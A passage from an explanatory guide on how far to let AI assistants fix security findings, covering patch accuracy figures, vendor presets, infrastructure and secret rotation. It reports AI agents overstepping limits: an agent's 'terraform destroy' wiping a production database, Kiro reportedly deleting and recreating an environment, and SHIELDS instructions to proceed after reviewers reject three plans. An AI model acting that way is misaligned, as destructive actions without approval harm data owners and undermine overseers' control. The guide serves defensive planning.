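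An assistant could look for the missing rule in the company's internal documents, but Czarniak warns that these are often stale or contradictory, and that an agent may take an outdated diagram as proof of a safeguard that no longer exists. An assistant given only one scanner warning can also focus on that line and overlook a larger design flaw in the same file. Authorisation fixes tend to involve several files, and Czarniak singles out automatic rewrites of authorisation flaws as a high risk for logic errors. Authorisation tickets should stay with people until the system's owner has written down who may do what.

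*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found a similar pattern, with most applications clustered in stages of security work that give immediate, verifiable feedback. Its defensive examples include remediation. But that feedback is only as good as the test behind it, and there is no test for the salary report.

### How often AI-written patches are correct

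The broadest review of the evidence is *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at NIST, the University of Grenoble and the University of Maryland. They used AI agents to search more than 50,000 papers, company reports and incident accounts for demonstrations on real software. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 128 dated results they kept, rating each for autonomy (how much work a person still had to do) and correctness (how many of the delivered results the recipient or an independent reviewer judged to be right). The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

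Lbath and colleagues conclude that agents had patched real vulnerabilities without human intervention by October 2025. By then, for example, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. For patching systems that anyone can sign up for, they grade correctness as "capable", meaning that most results hold up but each is still worth checking. They give the higher grade, "expert", only to systems that selected partners can use. Where a source gave no success rate, they chose the grade from other evidence, so the grades rest partly on judgement.

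Lbath and colleagues also found that remediation was the least measured of the tasks they studied. Independent parties had confirmed the best results for finding vulnerabilities. The best evidence available for patching was reports with checkable details, and for checking patches it was mostly the developers' own accounts. Apart from those accounts, no publicly available system has been shown to check patches without human help.

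The survey brings together several figures that bear on a first scope. They measure different things.

| Fixes | What the researchers or operators counted | Result | Limit of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated library updates from Dependabot, GitHub's update tool (2021 study) | Updates that projects accepted, and updates that broke the build | 65% accepted, 3% broke the build | An update can change behaviour without breaking the build |
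| AI-written patches from Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits | Patches that maintainers merged | 69% | Maintainers may merge a wrong patch or decline a correct one |
| Fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partners | Fixes that someone later rolled back | 0.53% | OpenAI's own figure |
| AI-written fixes on PatchEval-Verified, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities that three models fixed | 80% to 84% | Prepared test cases |
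| 4,080 security fixes (2017 study) | Fixes that did not fully remove the flaw | About 7% | Fixes from before language models wrote patches |

The Defense Factory figure of about one rollback in 190 fixes is the most impressive, but it leaves out incomplete fixes. Teams roll back a change when something stops working, so they have no reason to roll back a patch that breaks nothing but leaves the vulnerability in place. The 2017 study by Li and Paxson looked for such patches and found that about one fix in fourteen was incomplete. Because the two figures measure different failures, they aren't evidence that the AI system does better than earlier developers did. An organisation should count incomplete fixes separately from fixes that break something.

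Merge rates have a different weakness, because they can be high even when few of the reported vulnerabilities have been fixed. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, but they had fixed only 24% of the 2,118 vulnerabilities that the programme had reported by November 2026. A vendor that quotes only the merge rate may lead a customer to overestimate how much of the backlog will disappear.

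The Dependabot figures are the closest match to the first class of fix. Dependabot proposes version updates by fixed rules, so the study does not measure how a language model performs. It does suggest that routine updates rarely break a build and that a team may not need an AI assistant to change a version number. The assistant becomes more useful when somebody has to read the release notes or write a missing test.

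#### When a patch must pass both tests

A usable patch must block the attack and keep the program working, but a patch can do one without the other. The success rate on one test therefore overstates the share of usable patches unless every patch that passes it also passes the other. Suppose an assistant writes 100 patches, of which 85 block the attack and 85 pass the function tests. If the same 15 patches fail both tests, 85 are usable. If the failures don't overlap, 30 patches fail one test each and only 70 are usable. A buyer who sees only the two rates can't tell which is the case.

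The published comparisons that Lbath and colleagues cite rarely help with this. The PatchEval-Verified results give one rate per model and don't separate failed patches that left the flaw open from those that broke something. Lbath and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark study by Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee in which a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. Rerunning the original attack and running normal function tests wouldn't necessarily detect those.

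A joint pass rate can include patches that leave the underlying cause in place. For this reason, Lbath and colleagues call defeating the known attack and passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient." The corrected thumbnail line shows how a patch can pass both tests and still need work. A second AI model can't fully replace the reviewer either. On one benchmark, an AI judge disagreed with a careful human reading of fixes in 15% of cases.

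An organisation can get a better estimate for its own code by recording whether each proposed fix passed both tests, only the attack test, only the function tests, or neither. It should also record any fault the reviewer found after both tests passed. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, add that success at a task does not show whether an agent stayed within its scope, so the record should include the files the agent changed. When the organisation decides whether to widen the scope, it has to decide how many successes are enough.

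### Where GitLab and GitHub draw the line

Vendors set their own limits on what their assistants will try to fix. These limits are useful, but they serve a different purpose from the organisation's eligibility rule, which sets what an assistant may fix.

**GitLab's list of weakness types.** GitLab offers its "Resolve with AI" feature for 45 weakness types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. With help from automated tests and security experts, the company chose types for which the model tends to suggest good fixes. Many are good candidates for a first scope, including SQL injection and command injection. But the July 2026 list also includes improper authentication, authentication bypass and violations of least privilege (the principle that an account should have only the permissions it needs). GitLab could not know which customer's login code protects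 a payroll system, or how much harm a wrong fix would do there.

Some less alarming entries also need care, such as the use of a weak hash, a function that turns a password into a scrambled value for storage. The repair looks like a one-word change to a stronger function. But if the application then uses the new function at login and compares the results with the old stored values, no existing user can log in. A test that creates a new account and logs in with it would still pass.

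An organisation can start from GitLab's list and remove every weakness type that involves login, permissions or encryption, but it then needs a way to enforce the shorter list. The planning page for the group-wide feature, GitLab's *\[Crawl\] Automated Triage and Remediation (API)*, includes weakness type among the settings that customers should be able to control. The release note on the same page mentions only severity, whether the feature runs automatically or on demand, and the number of open merge requests. Until a team has confirmed that it can filter by weakness type, it can leave the feature off in any project that contains excluded code.

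**GitLab's presets.** Security managers can apply one of three ready-made sets of rules to many projects at once. GitLab's *Manage security configuration profiles* gave these values in November 2026:

| Setting | Conservative | Standard | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixes: lowest severity | High | Medium | Info |
| Code fixes: how they start | On demand | Automatically | Automatically |
| Code fixes: open merge requests | Up to 5 | Up to 15 | No limit |
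| Library updates: lowest severity | High | High | Info |
| Library updates: largest version step | Minor | Minor | Major |
| Library updates: open merge requests | Up to 5 | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |

Of these settings, only the version step concerns how difficult the change is. The others mostly control how many fixes arrive and how quickly. The Conservative preset selects flaws of high severity or above, some of which are probably in login or other sensitive code. A cautious manager who chooses this preset gets fewer requests, but each may be as risky as before.

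The limits on open merge requests matter because they protect the reviewers. One GitLab customer applied these profiles to 136 projects in the first week. If the limits apply to each project, as GitLab states for its separate library-update profile, the Standard preset would allow that customer up to 6,120 open requests (136 × 45), and the Conservative preset would allow 1,360. At an hour per review, even 1,360 requests would take one person most of a working year. A team should therefore try the Conservative preset on a few well-tested projects before applying any profile to a whole group.

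Presets also change. GitLab's *Add triage and remediation presets values*, the code change that first defined them, set the Standard preset to update libraries for flaws of medium severity and above, with up to 10 open requests. GitLab has since raised the threshold to high and the limit to 30. Under the original design, a project on the Standard preset stores no settings of its own and uses GitLab's current defaults. If GitLab has kept that design, it can change a customer's scope without any action by the customer. An organisation should write the values it wants into its own rule and compare them with the product's after each upgrade.

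**GitHub's confirmation of fixes.** GitHub's agentic autofix, which was in public preview in July 2026, has no comparable list of weakness types. GitHub announced it for all code scanning alerts, including those from other companies' scanners, and said it reruns the original analysis to confirm each fix. According to GitHub's documentation, however, the repeated scan covers only the standard rules, and the quality of fixes for other companies' alerts isn't guaranteed.

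Organisations often add their own rules, called custom queries, to catch mistakes specific to their code, such as calling an internal payment function without checking the currency. A clean standard scan doesn't show that the assistant has fixed such a mistake, because the standard scan wouldn't have found it in the first place. The alert can still be eligible if the team's pipeline runs the custom query on the proposed change and the query finds the flaw in the old code but not the new.

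GitHub also lets users select several alerts for the assistant to fix in one pull request. This means fewer reviews, but it makes faults harder to isolate. If one of five fixes breaks the checkout page, a quick rollback reverses all five and reopens four vulnerabilities the assistant had fixed correctly. One alert per pull request is a better starting rule.

### Why major upgrades and untested code should wait

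If SheetReader's maintainers had fixed the flaw only in version 3.0, the ticket would still be labelled "dependency update" and the scanner's suggested fix would still be a single new version number, but the work could be much larger. Version 3.0 might rename the functions that the expenses application calls, or return amounts as text instead of numbers. Developers would then have to find and rewrite all the affected code.

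GitLab's *Agentic breaking change resolution* describes a feature in which an agent starts when the pipeline fails on a library update, edits the application and runs the pipeline again. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent continues on the same merge request until the pipeline passes. This could save days of tedious work on an application with thorough tests. If the tests are sparse, the agent will stop at the first version that passes them, even if that version mishandles something they don't cover. The agent also won't start if the upgrade changes the program's behaviour without causing a test to fail.

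GitLab's planning document *Auto-Remediation with automatic bumping of dependencies* supports some caution. It judged AI feasible for small and minor updates but noted that data for major versions was lacking. That judgement was about an experiment, but by July 2026 the product let customers cap updates at patch, minor or major versions (GitLab, 2026). A team should check the cap after turning on any related feature. In GitLab's default profile for library updates, the limit to patch and minor versions applies "unless agentic breaking-change resolution is enabled", so turning on the repair agent may also admit major upgrades. If a project has both that profile and a preset, GitLab uses only the one applied first.

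Before a team commits to a major upgrade, it should look for a backport, which is a copy of the fix for an older release. If the SheetReader fix were backported to the 2.4 line, the team would need only an ordinary small update. AI systems may help produce more backports. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers merged every backport that one research agent submitted for the Linux kernel.

Untested code has the same problem in a simpler form. If a project has no tests for its invoice page, the pipeline passes any change the assistant makes to it. A busy reviewer who sees a confident summary and a green tick on the pull request may then assume that someone has checked the page.

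The remedy is to write tests before the fix. A developer can run the current invoice page on twenty real cases, with the names removed, and store the results as the expected output. The assistant may draft these tests, as long as a person who knows the page confirms the stored results are right. Otherwise the tests may preserve an old mistake or record the vulnerability as expected behaviour. The tests should go into the main version before the fix, in a separate change, so nobody can adjust them to suit it.

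Lbath and colleagues advise operators to merge automatic library updates once the tests have passed, which goes further than a first scope does. This amounts to the apply level if no person approves each update. They label the advice as their own deduction, not tested against public records. It may be sensible for a project whose tests have already caught several bad updates, but a team that has just written its first tests doesn't yet know what they miss.

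### Why low severity does not make a fix safe

A ticket's severity score describes the flaw, not the fix. New adopters often want to start with low-severity tickets because they assume little can go wrong, but the fix for a minor flaw can still be risky.

A small fix for a low-rated flaw can still break a website. GitLab's list includes a cookie that lacks the HttpOnly setting, which stops scripts on the page from reading it. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the visitor's browser, often to remember that the visitor has logged in. Scanners often rate the missing setting as low severity because an attacker needs a second flaw to exploit it. The fix adds one word, but if the site's own script reads the cookie to keep the shopping basket up to date, the change empties every customer's basket.

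A related entry on the list is the SameSite setting, which controls whether the browser sends a cookie when the visitor arrives from another site. The strictest value blocks this completely, but it can also log customers out when they return from an external payment page, after they have paid and before the shop has recorded the order. A test that stays on the shop's own pages would not reveal this problem.

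By contrast, the command injection on the photo site could let an attacker take over the server, and most scanners would rate it high or critical. Its fix is one line with a clear attack test, and the team can reverse it in minutes. Under a rule that admits only low-severity tickets, the assistant would work on the cookies while the command injection waited for a person.

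## Why to hold back privileged infrastructure and production configuration

A team can try the cookie and command injection fixes on a copy of the application before customers see them. A change to an identity provider or a live firewall is much harder to try out, because its effect depends on all the systems that rely on that provider or firewall, and a copy rarely includes them. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. To turn this advice into an exclusion, a team needs a test for each class that two people would apply the same way.

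### A test for privileged infrastructure

A system is privileged if control of it gives control of other systems. The test is whether an attacker who had completely taken over the system could log in to, change or erase any others without finding another flaw.

| System | What it does | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Checks logins for many applications | Log in to those applications as any employee |
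| Cloud permission policies | Set what each account may do in the cloud | Grant themselves access to any resource |
| Hypervisor | Runs several virtual machines on one physical server | Read, alter or stop every machine on that server |
| Deployment pipeline | Builds and installs new versions of applications | Add their own code to every application it installs |
| Backup system | Copies data and restores it after a failure | Read the copies, or delete them before attacking the originals |
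| Device management | Installs software and settings on staff laptops | Run a program on every laptop |

A web server can usually read and change its own database, so the test should ignore components that serve only the application in question. Otherwise almost every system would count as privileged.

Teams can easily overlook the backup system because customers never use it, but they would need it to undo a bad fix elsewhere. If an assistant tightens a storage permission and the nightly backup can no longer write its files, the team may not notice until a database fails and the newest copy is three months old.

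A system can also become privileged when another system starts to trust it. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The tool meets the test for privileged infrastructure, even though it would look harmless in an inventory. A team should repeat the test whenever it connects a system to something new.

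### A test for production configuration

A setting is production configuration if changing it alters a live service, meaning that customers or staff could notice a difference after someone saves a new value and does nothing else. Firewall rules, database connection limits, time limits and the records that connect a web address to a server all qualify. So does a value that takes effect only at the next restart. Changing such a value is often worse, because the service may fail weeks later, when nobody remembers the change.

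An environment's name doesn't reliably show whether a setting affects production. A setting in a folder called "staging" (a rehearsal copy of the service) counts as production configuration if staging sends email through the same mail server as the live service. A file marked "production" may describe a service the company has switched off, but someone should confirm that before treating the ticket as harmless.

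### Ordinary repositories with privileged effects

Suppose a company has a small program, in a repository called `new-starter`, that creates accounts for new employees by running a command with the employee's name and group. A scanner finds a command injection flaw in it. The ticket is labeled "code finding", and the repository's name doesn't suggest any connection to logins. But whenever a developer merges a change, the pipeline copies the program to a server that holds an administrator's credentials for the identity provider.

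The assistant makes the same repair as on the photo site, so the command now receives the name and group as separate values. When a manager left the group blank, the old command contained only the name, and the account tool put the new employee in a default group with no access. The new command passes an empty second value, which the tool treats as every group. The repair fixes the injection flaw, but the next employee whose manager leaves the group blank will be able to open the payroll system.

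Many companies keep configuration such as firewall rules in a repository, and a pipeline applies each merged change to the live network. A developer who approves such a pull request is approving a production change, even if the review looks like any other.

To find these cases, a team can start from the pipelines instead of the repository names. For each repository, it lists the systems where a merge installs something and the credentials the installing job holds. It then gives the repository the strictest classification of any system on that list.

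### When the record differs from the live system

Teams often describe their servers, networks and databases in files and use a tool to make the live systems match, a practice called infrastructure as code. Terraform, a widely used tool for this, keeps a state file that records the live resources it manages. Before it changes anything, Terraform can print a plan that lists what it will create, alter and delete.

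Live systems tend to drift from their configuration files. Suppose the file limits a database to 200 connections, but an engineer raised the live limit to 500 by hand during a sale. Months later, an assistant adds a line to the file that requires encrypted connections. When the pipeline applies the file, Terraform turns on encryption but also resets the limit to 200, and at the next busy hour the shop runs out of connections and turns customers away. A reviewer could prevent the outage by reading Terraform's plan, which lists both changes, but not by reading only the pull request, which shows just the new line.

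A wrong state file can do far more damage. The newsletter writer alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how he lost the live systems of an online course platform in February 2026. He was using the AI coding agent Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud, so this was not a security fix. The failure had several steps:

1. He had changed computers and left the state file behind. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and began to create duplicates.
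2. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform's live systems. He didn't notice.
4. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. He let it run.

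The command removed the network, the servers and the database, along with the automatic backups, which belonged to the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account, and restored the data 24 hours later. One table held more than 1.9 million rows. He blames himself, and says the agent had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate.

`terraform destroy` would have been a reasonable command if the state file had listed only the duplicates. The typical danger with infrastructure is that a change can be correct according to the record and disastrous for the running system.

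### When the tool deletes and recreates a resource

Some settings can be chosen only when a resource is created, such as encrypted storage on some cloud databases. If a scanner reports that a customer database has unencrypted storage, the obvious fix is to change one word in a Terraform file from `false` to `true`. Terraform may then delete the database and create an encrypted, empty one. The next scan would mark the finding as fixed even though the new database has no customer data in it.

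An engineer who knows the product would instead make an encrypted copy of the data, create a new database from it and move the application over. This migration takes preparation and often a short interruption, but neither the finding nor the one-word fix shows that it is necessary. The plan would show the deletion, and deletion protection, if switched on, would block it.

Press reports describe a deletion of this kind in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times first reported it and, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment," and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

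Amazon confirms the disruption but attributes it to a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions. It says the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon does not say how long the disruption lasted or comment on the reported deletion. It also denies that a second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other incident took place elsewhere in the company.

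AWS never released its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents about later incidents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting the documents were written for. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

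The two versions of the December event differ, but in both an account had more power over a live system than it should have had. Afterwards, Amazon required a colleague's review for production access. The case therefore supports limiting what an assistant's account can do to live systems, whether or not Kiro made a bad decision. It doesn't show that AI tools cause more outages than engineers do. The outage was also small, and nobody reported that it involved a security fix.

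### When the fix locks out the people who would undo it

Many companies keep an emergency administrator account, or break-glass account, for when the normal login system fails. It may have a long password kept in a safe and no second login step, because that step depends on the system that might be down. A cloud configuration check will probably flag the account for lacking multifactor authentication.

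Suppose an assistant fixes the finding by requiring the second login step. The scan passes, and nobody is affected because nobody uses the account. Four months later, the identity provider fails. The engineers get the password from the safe, but they can't log in without a code from the system they are trying to repair. NHIMG, a group that publishes guidance on machine identities, cites this type of change as a technically correct fix that can still be unsafe. Its page is an opinion and reports no incidents, but the mechanism is simple enough for teams to check on their own systems.

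A lockout can also be immediate. If an assistant limits remote administration of a server to the company's private network, and engineers reach that network through the same server, they lose access to both. Even if the ticket contains correct rollback instructions, nobody can get in to follow them. For changes to logins, firewalls and remote access, a team should answer "yes" to the question about undoing a change only if engineers can undo it without using the access it might break.

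### A database port open to the internet

A more ordinary ticket shows how users can lose service while every check passes. Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, a common database that listens for connections on port 5432. A scanner reports that anyone on the internet can reach the port. This is a serious finding, because an attacker can try stolen passwords or exploit a flaw in the database itself. The assistant looks up the shop's servers, sees that they all have internal addresses, and changes the firewall rule:

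```
# before: any address may connect
allow port 5432 from 0.0.0.0/0
# after: only internal addresses may connect
allow port 5432 from 10.0.0.0/8
```

The change takes effect at 10:00, and the shop still takes orders. At 10:05, the scanner can no longer connect from outside, and the finding closes.

But the firm that runs the shop's warehouse keeps a replica, a copy of the database that receives each change as it happens. An engineer who has since left set it up through the open port, and nobody wrote it down. At 10:00 the replica stops receiving changes, but the shop's monitoring screens show no warning. The warehouse can still read stock levels from the replica, but they are the levels from 10:00, so it keeps reserving goods that the shop has already sold.

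The main database can also run out of disk space. PostgreSQL can be set to keep a log of every change until the replica has collected it. If the log grows by 20 gigabytes an hour and the disk has 300 gigabytes free, the disk fills after 15 hours. Unless someone has set a limit on the log, the database stops at about 1:00 the next morning, and the shop stops with it. The engineer on call sees a full disk and has no obvious reason to connect it to a firewall ticket that closed the day before.

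The failure can also be delayed. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the replica might keep working for days and fail when someone restarts it. A team that watched the service for an hour after the change would see nothing wrong.

The correct fix is to have the rule also allow the replica's one address, at least until the two firms set up a private connection. Restoring the old rule would also reconnect the replica, but it would expose the database to the whole internet again.

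This ticket might well have passed all four eligibility questions. The team can restore a firewall rule in seconds, a scan can show that the port is closed, the database team is the known owner, and the records list only the shop as using the database. But the records omit the replica, so the blast radius looks smaller than it is, and the rollback doesn't help for the first few hours because nobody knows it is needed. For production configuration, the answers depend on the information most likely to be missing, so excluding the whole category is safer than judging each ticket.

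A person could have made the same mistake. The best protection is to list every address that logged in to the database in the previous month or so, leaving out failed attempts because strangers constantly try any open port. An assistant with permission to read the logs could produce that list faster than an engineer. The engineer's advantage is that she can then phone the warehouse firm to ask about an unfamiliar address, choose a quiet hour for the change, and be there when the disk starts to fill.

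### What SHIELDS achieved on test machines

Some of these fixes are repetitive, and assistants can do many of them. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that hardens operating systems, which means changing their settings to make them harder to attack. The agents tried to meet the US Defense Information Systems Agency's published rules for secure servers. The work was a student project at Texas A&M University, sponsored and mentored by the defence company L3Harris.

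In SHIELDS, a scanner called OpenSCAP lists the settings that break a rule. A fixed filter removes all findings about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could lose data or stop the machine from starting. A triage agent then sorts the rest into those that are safe to fix, those that need a person and those that are too dangerous to automate. For each remaining finding, one agent proposes a fix and two others assess it, one for quality and one for possible harm to the system. The agent that proposed the fix then runs the commands, and OpenSCAP checks that single rule again. If the check fails, the agent can use the error messages to try again, up to three attempts in all.

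Hamara and colleagues tried six language models on three Linux virtual machines, restoring a clean copy of the machine before each run. The table shows the findings each model had fixed after three passes.

| Model | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 13 (31%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 110 of 150 (73%) |
| Mercury 2 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 31 of 59 (53%) | 108 of 150 (72%) |
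| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 18 (28%) | 24 of 62 (39%) | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1 of 13 (8%) | 26 of 60 (43%) | 48 of 150 (32%) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 4 of 13 (31%) | 18 of 59 (31%) | 39 of 150 (26%) |
| Trinity Large | 4 of 11 (36%) | 22 of 61 (36%) | 37 of 150 (25%) |

The paper's headline figure of 73% is the best of these 18 results. The same model fixed less than a third of the findings on the small machine. Hamara and colleagues suggest that all three machines share a core of difficult findings, and that the large one also has many easy ones, such as wrong file permissions. If so, an organisation's result would depend heavily on how many of the findings on its servers are easy to fix.

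Hamara and colleagues describe the large machine as starting with approximately 250 findings, but they report results out of 150 and don't explain the difference. Measured against 250, the best result would be 44%. Most of the models were ones that an organisation can run on its own hardware, so a stronger model might well fix more.

Even a higher success rate would not show whether the fixes would break anything on a live server, because a fix counts as a success when OpenSCAP finds that the rule is satisfied. Suppose a rule requires the server to refuse an outdated form of encryption. On a test machine, the agent turns it off, the scan passes and SHIELDS records a success. On the company's real server, an old payroll program uses that encryption to connect once a month, so the same fix would stop employees from being paid. The experiment had no payroll program, no users, and no settings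 that an engineer had changed by hand in an emergency. Failures also had no lasting consequences, because the next run began from a clean copy.

In the instructions that Hamara and colleagues publish in full, the agent that writes fixes must get its plan approved before running any commands. But if the reviewers reject three plans, it is instructed to "proceed with your best plan". This is acceptable on a disposable machine, but on a live server it would let the agent go ahead without approval on the fixes that reviewers objected to most. The safety agent is also instructed to object only to serious harm, such as an unreachable machine or a stopped critical service. Those checks would not cover a replica on somebody else's network.

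Hamara and colleagues leave for future work a formal rollback system and reviewers that account for the software on the target machine. An organisation would need both before it could use such a system on its own servers. Until then, it can safely use one on copies of them. SHIELDS collects its successful fixes into a script for Ansible, a tool that applies the same changes to many servers, and engineers could correct and test that script before anyone runs it in production.

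### Three policies for excluded systems

An organisation that won't let an assistant change sensitive systems freely still has a choice about how much help to accept.

| Policy | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | All the diagnosis and repair time, and a longer wait for each fix | Human mistakes, and sensitive systems that ordinary tickets affect indirectly |
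| The assistant proposes and a person carries out | Review time, and access for the assistant to live settings and logs | Plans that a person approves without understanding them |
| The assistant chooses among pre-tested scripts | Engineers' time to write, test and update the scripts | A wrong choice of script, target or value, and findings with no script |

#### Full exclusion

Full exclusion is the easiest policy to enforce, because the assistant's account needs no access to the systems. It also protects confidential details, such as the network layout, that would help an attacker. But it can leave engineers with a lot of manual work. Hamara and colleagues cite an estimate by SteelCloud, which sells compliance software, that keeping one server in line with the defence agency's rules by hand takes about 16 hours a year. For 200 servers, that would be 3,200 hours a year, or nearly two engineers'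 full working time. SteelCloud benefits from a high estimate, but even half that time would be a lot of tedious work, in which tired people make mistakes.

#### Proposals that people carry out

Under this policy, the assistant may investigate the finding and write the commands, and an engineer decides whether to run them. *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that sorts security findings and recommends fixes under the same arrangement, with human approval required for anything destructive or likely to affect production. The evaluation reports large reductions in alerts, in one case from 3,983 to 82, but that measures sorting and doesn't show whether the recommended fixes were right.

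The policy depends on what the engineer sees before approving. alexeyondata's agent explained why it would use `terraform destroy`, and the explanation seemed logical to him. Another approval button would probably not have saved the course platform's database, because he would have pressed it. A list of the resources the command would delete might have saved it, because the database would have been on the list. He now has the agent produce a plan, but he reads it and types every command himself. He also switched on deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

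A proposal for a production change should therefore include both the assistant's summary and output from the tool that will make the change. For the firewall ticket, the engineer needs the live rule, the proposed rule and a list of recent successful logins. If the proposal contains only a paragraph saying that the database is for internal use, she should send it back.

Under this policy, properly reviewing proposals also takes longer than it seems. If an assistant produces thirty proposals a day and one engineer has to check them all between other tasks, she will start to skim. A limit on open proposals is as useful here as it is for pull requests.

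#### Choice among pre-tested scripts

Czarniak allows only pre-tested workflows to carry out actions during incident response, and this policy applies the same limit to ordinary fixes. Czarniak's reason is that pre-tested workflows are predictable. Engineers can run a script on a copy of the system and know what it will do next time, whereas an assistant may write different commands each time it handles the same finding.

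Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Ansible, describes how such a system can work. Engineers write a rulebook that connects conditions to scripts. When a scanner reports a severe flaw that has no patch yet, the matching script moves the affected machine to an isolated network and tightens its firewall. Once the patch arrives, a second script installs it, checks that the application works, and removes the temporary restrictions. Engineers can use AI to draft a script, but they review and test it, and a digital signature then confirms that the version running in production is the one they approved. Red Hat notes that some critical systems can't tolerate isolation, so a script that is safe for one machine may be harmful on another.

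In Red Hat's basic design, the rulebook determines which script runs. An organisation that lets the assistant choose adds a source of error, because even a well-tested script can do harm with the wrong values. For example, a script might limit a port to a given range of addresses. If the assistant supplies `10.0.0.0/8` for the shop's database, the script will work as tested, but the warehouse replica will stop, as before.

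The script therefore has to check the live system as well as change it. For the database port, it could take these steps:

1. Compare the live firewall rule with the recorded one, and stop if they differ.
2. List the addresses that have logged in successfully in the past 35 days, and stop if the new rule would block any of them.
3. Save the old rule and apply the new one.
4. Restore the old rule after ten minutes unless an engineer confirms that she can still log in and that every replica is up to date.

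The second step would have revealed the warehouse's replica, because its address would have appeared in the list. The period is 35 days so that it includes monthly jobs, though it would miss an annual one. The fourth step protects against a lockout, because the old rule returns without anyone having to log in. Network engineers have long used the same safeguard when changing remote routers.

Scripts have limited coverage. The defence agency updates its rules every quarter, so engineers must keep revising the scripts, and a fixed script can't diagnose a failure and try another fix. Hamara and colleagues' main argument for SHIELDS is that it can do both. But further passes helped their best model only modestly. On the large machine, it fixed 98 findings in the first pass and 12 more in the next two. The weaker Nemotron model gained much more, going from 10 to 39. On a live server, each further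 attempt is also another untested change, so a person should take over after the first failure.

An organisation can use all three policies. Full exclusion suits the systems people need to recover from other failures, such as backups and emergency accounts, which generate few tickets and where a mistake could be permanent. Proposals suit unusual changes to firewalls and databases, because an assistant can gather the evidence quickly and an engineer can question it. Scripts are worth the effort only for fixes that recur, and engineers have to retest them whenever the service changes, because a safe script may no longer be safe after, for example, the database moves to a new network.

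## Why to hold back leaked and shared secrets

A key leaked in a repository keeps working until someone revokes it, which means making the system that issued it reject it. A scanner usually reports the file and line where it found the key, and an assistant can delete that line in seconds. The next scan of the current code may then find nothing wrong, even if the key still works.

### Why deleting a key does not fix the leak

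Git, the tool most teams use to store code, keeps the earlier versions of every file. According to HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets*, a deleted line stays readable in that history until someone purges it from the history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says copies can survive even a purge, in clones on colleagues' computers, other users' forks, cached pages on GitHub, and old pull requests. An assistant's pull request to remove a secret can also draw attention to it, because the page that shows the change displays the deleted line.

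If a key leaks in a public repository, a stranger may have it before the owner knows. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, notes in *Leaking secrets on GitHub what to do* that anyone can monitor new public commits, and that people do. It advises treating a leaked secret as compromised forever.

Many organisations nevertheless delete an exposed key without disabling it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including Amazon's cloud and the payment company Stripe. They emailed the organisations responsible and repeated their checks daily for two weeks. The number of exposed keys fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. The starting figures differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks.

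Demir and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap but did not test them. The operators may have thought deletion was enough, the keys may have been unused or harmless, or a key may have been hard to replace because it had several uses. After almost six months, the number of working keys had fallen further, to 660, but the number of exposures had risen again to 1,019. The researchers think organisations had accidentally exposed keys again.

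### How to replace a key in use

A safe replacement keeps the old key working until every service has a new one. It has seven steps:

1. **Find the owner.** This is the team that can create and revoke the key at the issuer, and it may not be the team whose code leaked it. GitGuardian warns that revocation may need special rights and approval. The owner should also look up what the key can do. One firmware developer told Demir and colleagues that a leaked key could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access.
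2. **Find every service that uses the key.** The team searches code and deployment settings, then compares the result with the issuer's log of recent requests.
3. **Issue a second key.** If possible, each service gets its own, so that a later leak affects only one. Where a system allows only one password per account, the team can create a second account.
4. **Move each service over.** HashiCorp advises putting the new secret in the vault, a central store that gives secrets to authorised programs, before anyone changes the code. Services that keep a copy of the old key in memory may need a restart.
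5. **Watch for use of the old key.** The watch has to cover the longest gap between two uses, which may be a week or a month.
6. **Revoke the old key.** Some issuers let the owner disable a key first and enable it again if something breaks. The team then confirms that the issuer refuses the old key.
7. **Check the logs for abuse.** The search starts from the day of the leak, not the day of the alert. It should include any accounts or keys that an intruder created with the leaked key, since those continue to work after its revocation.

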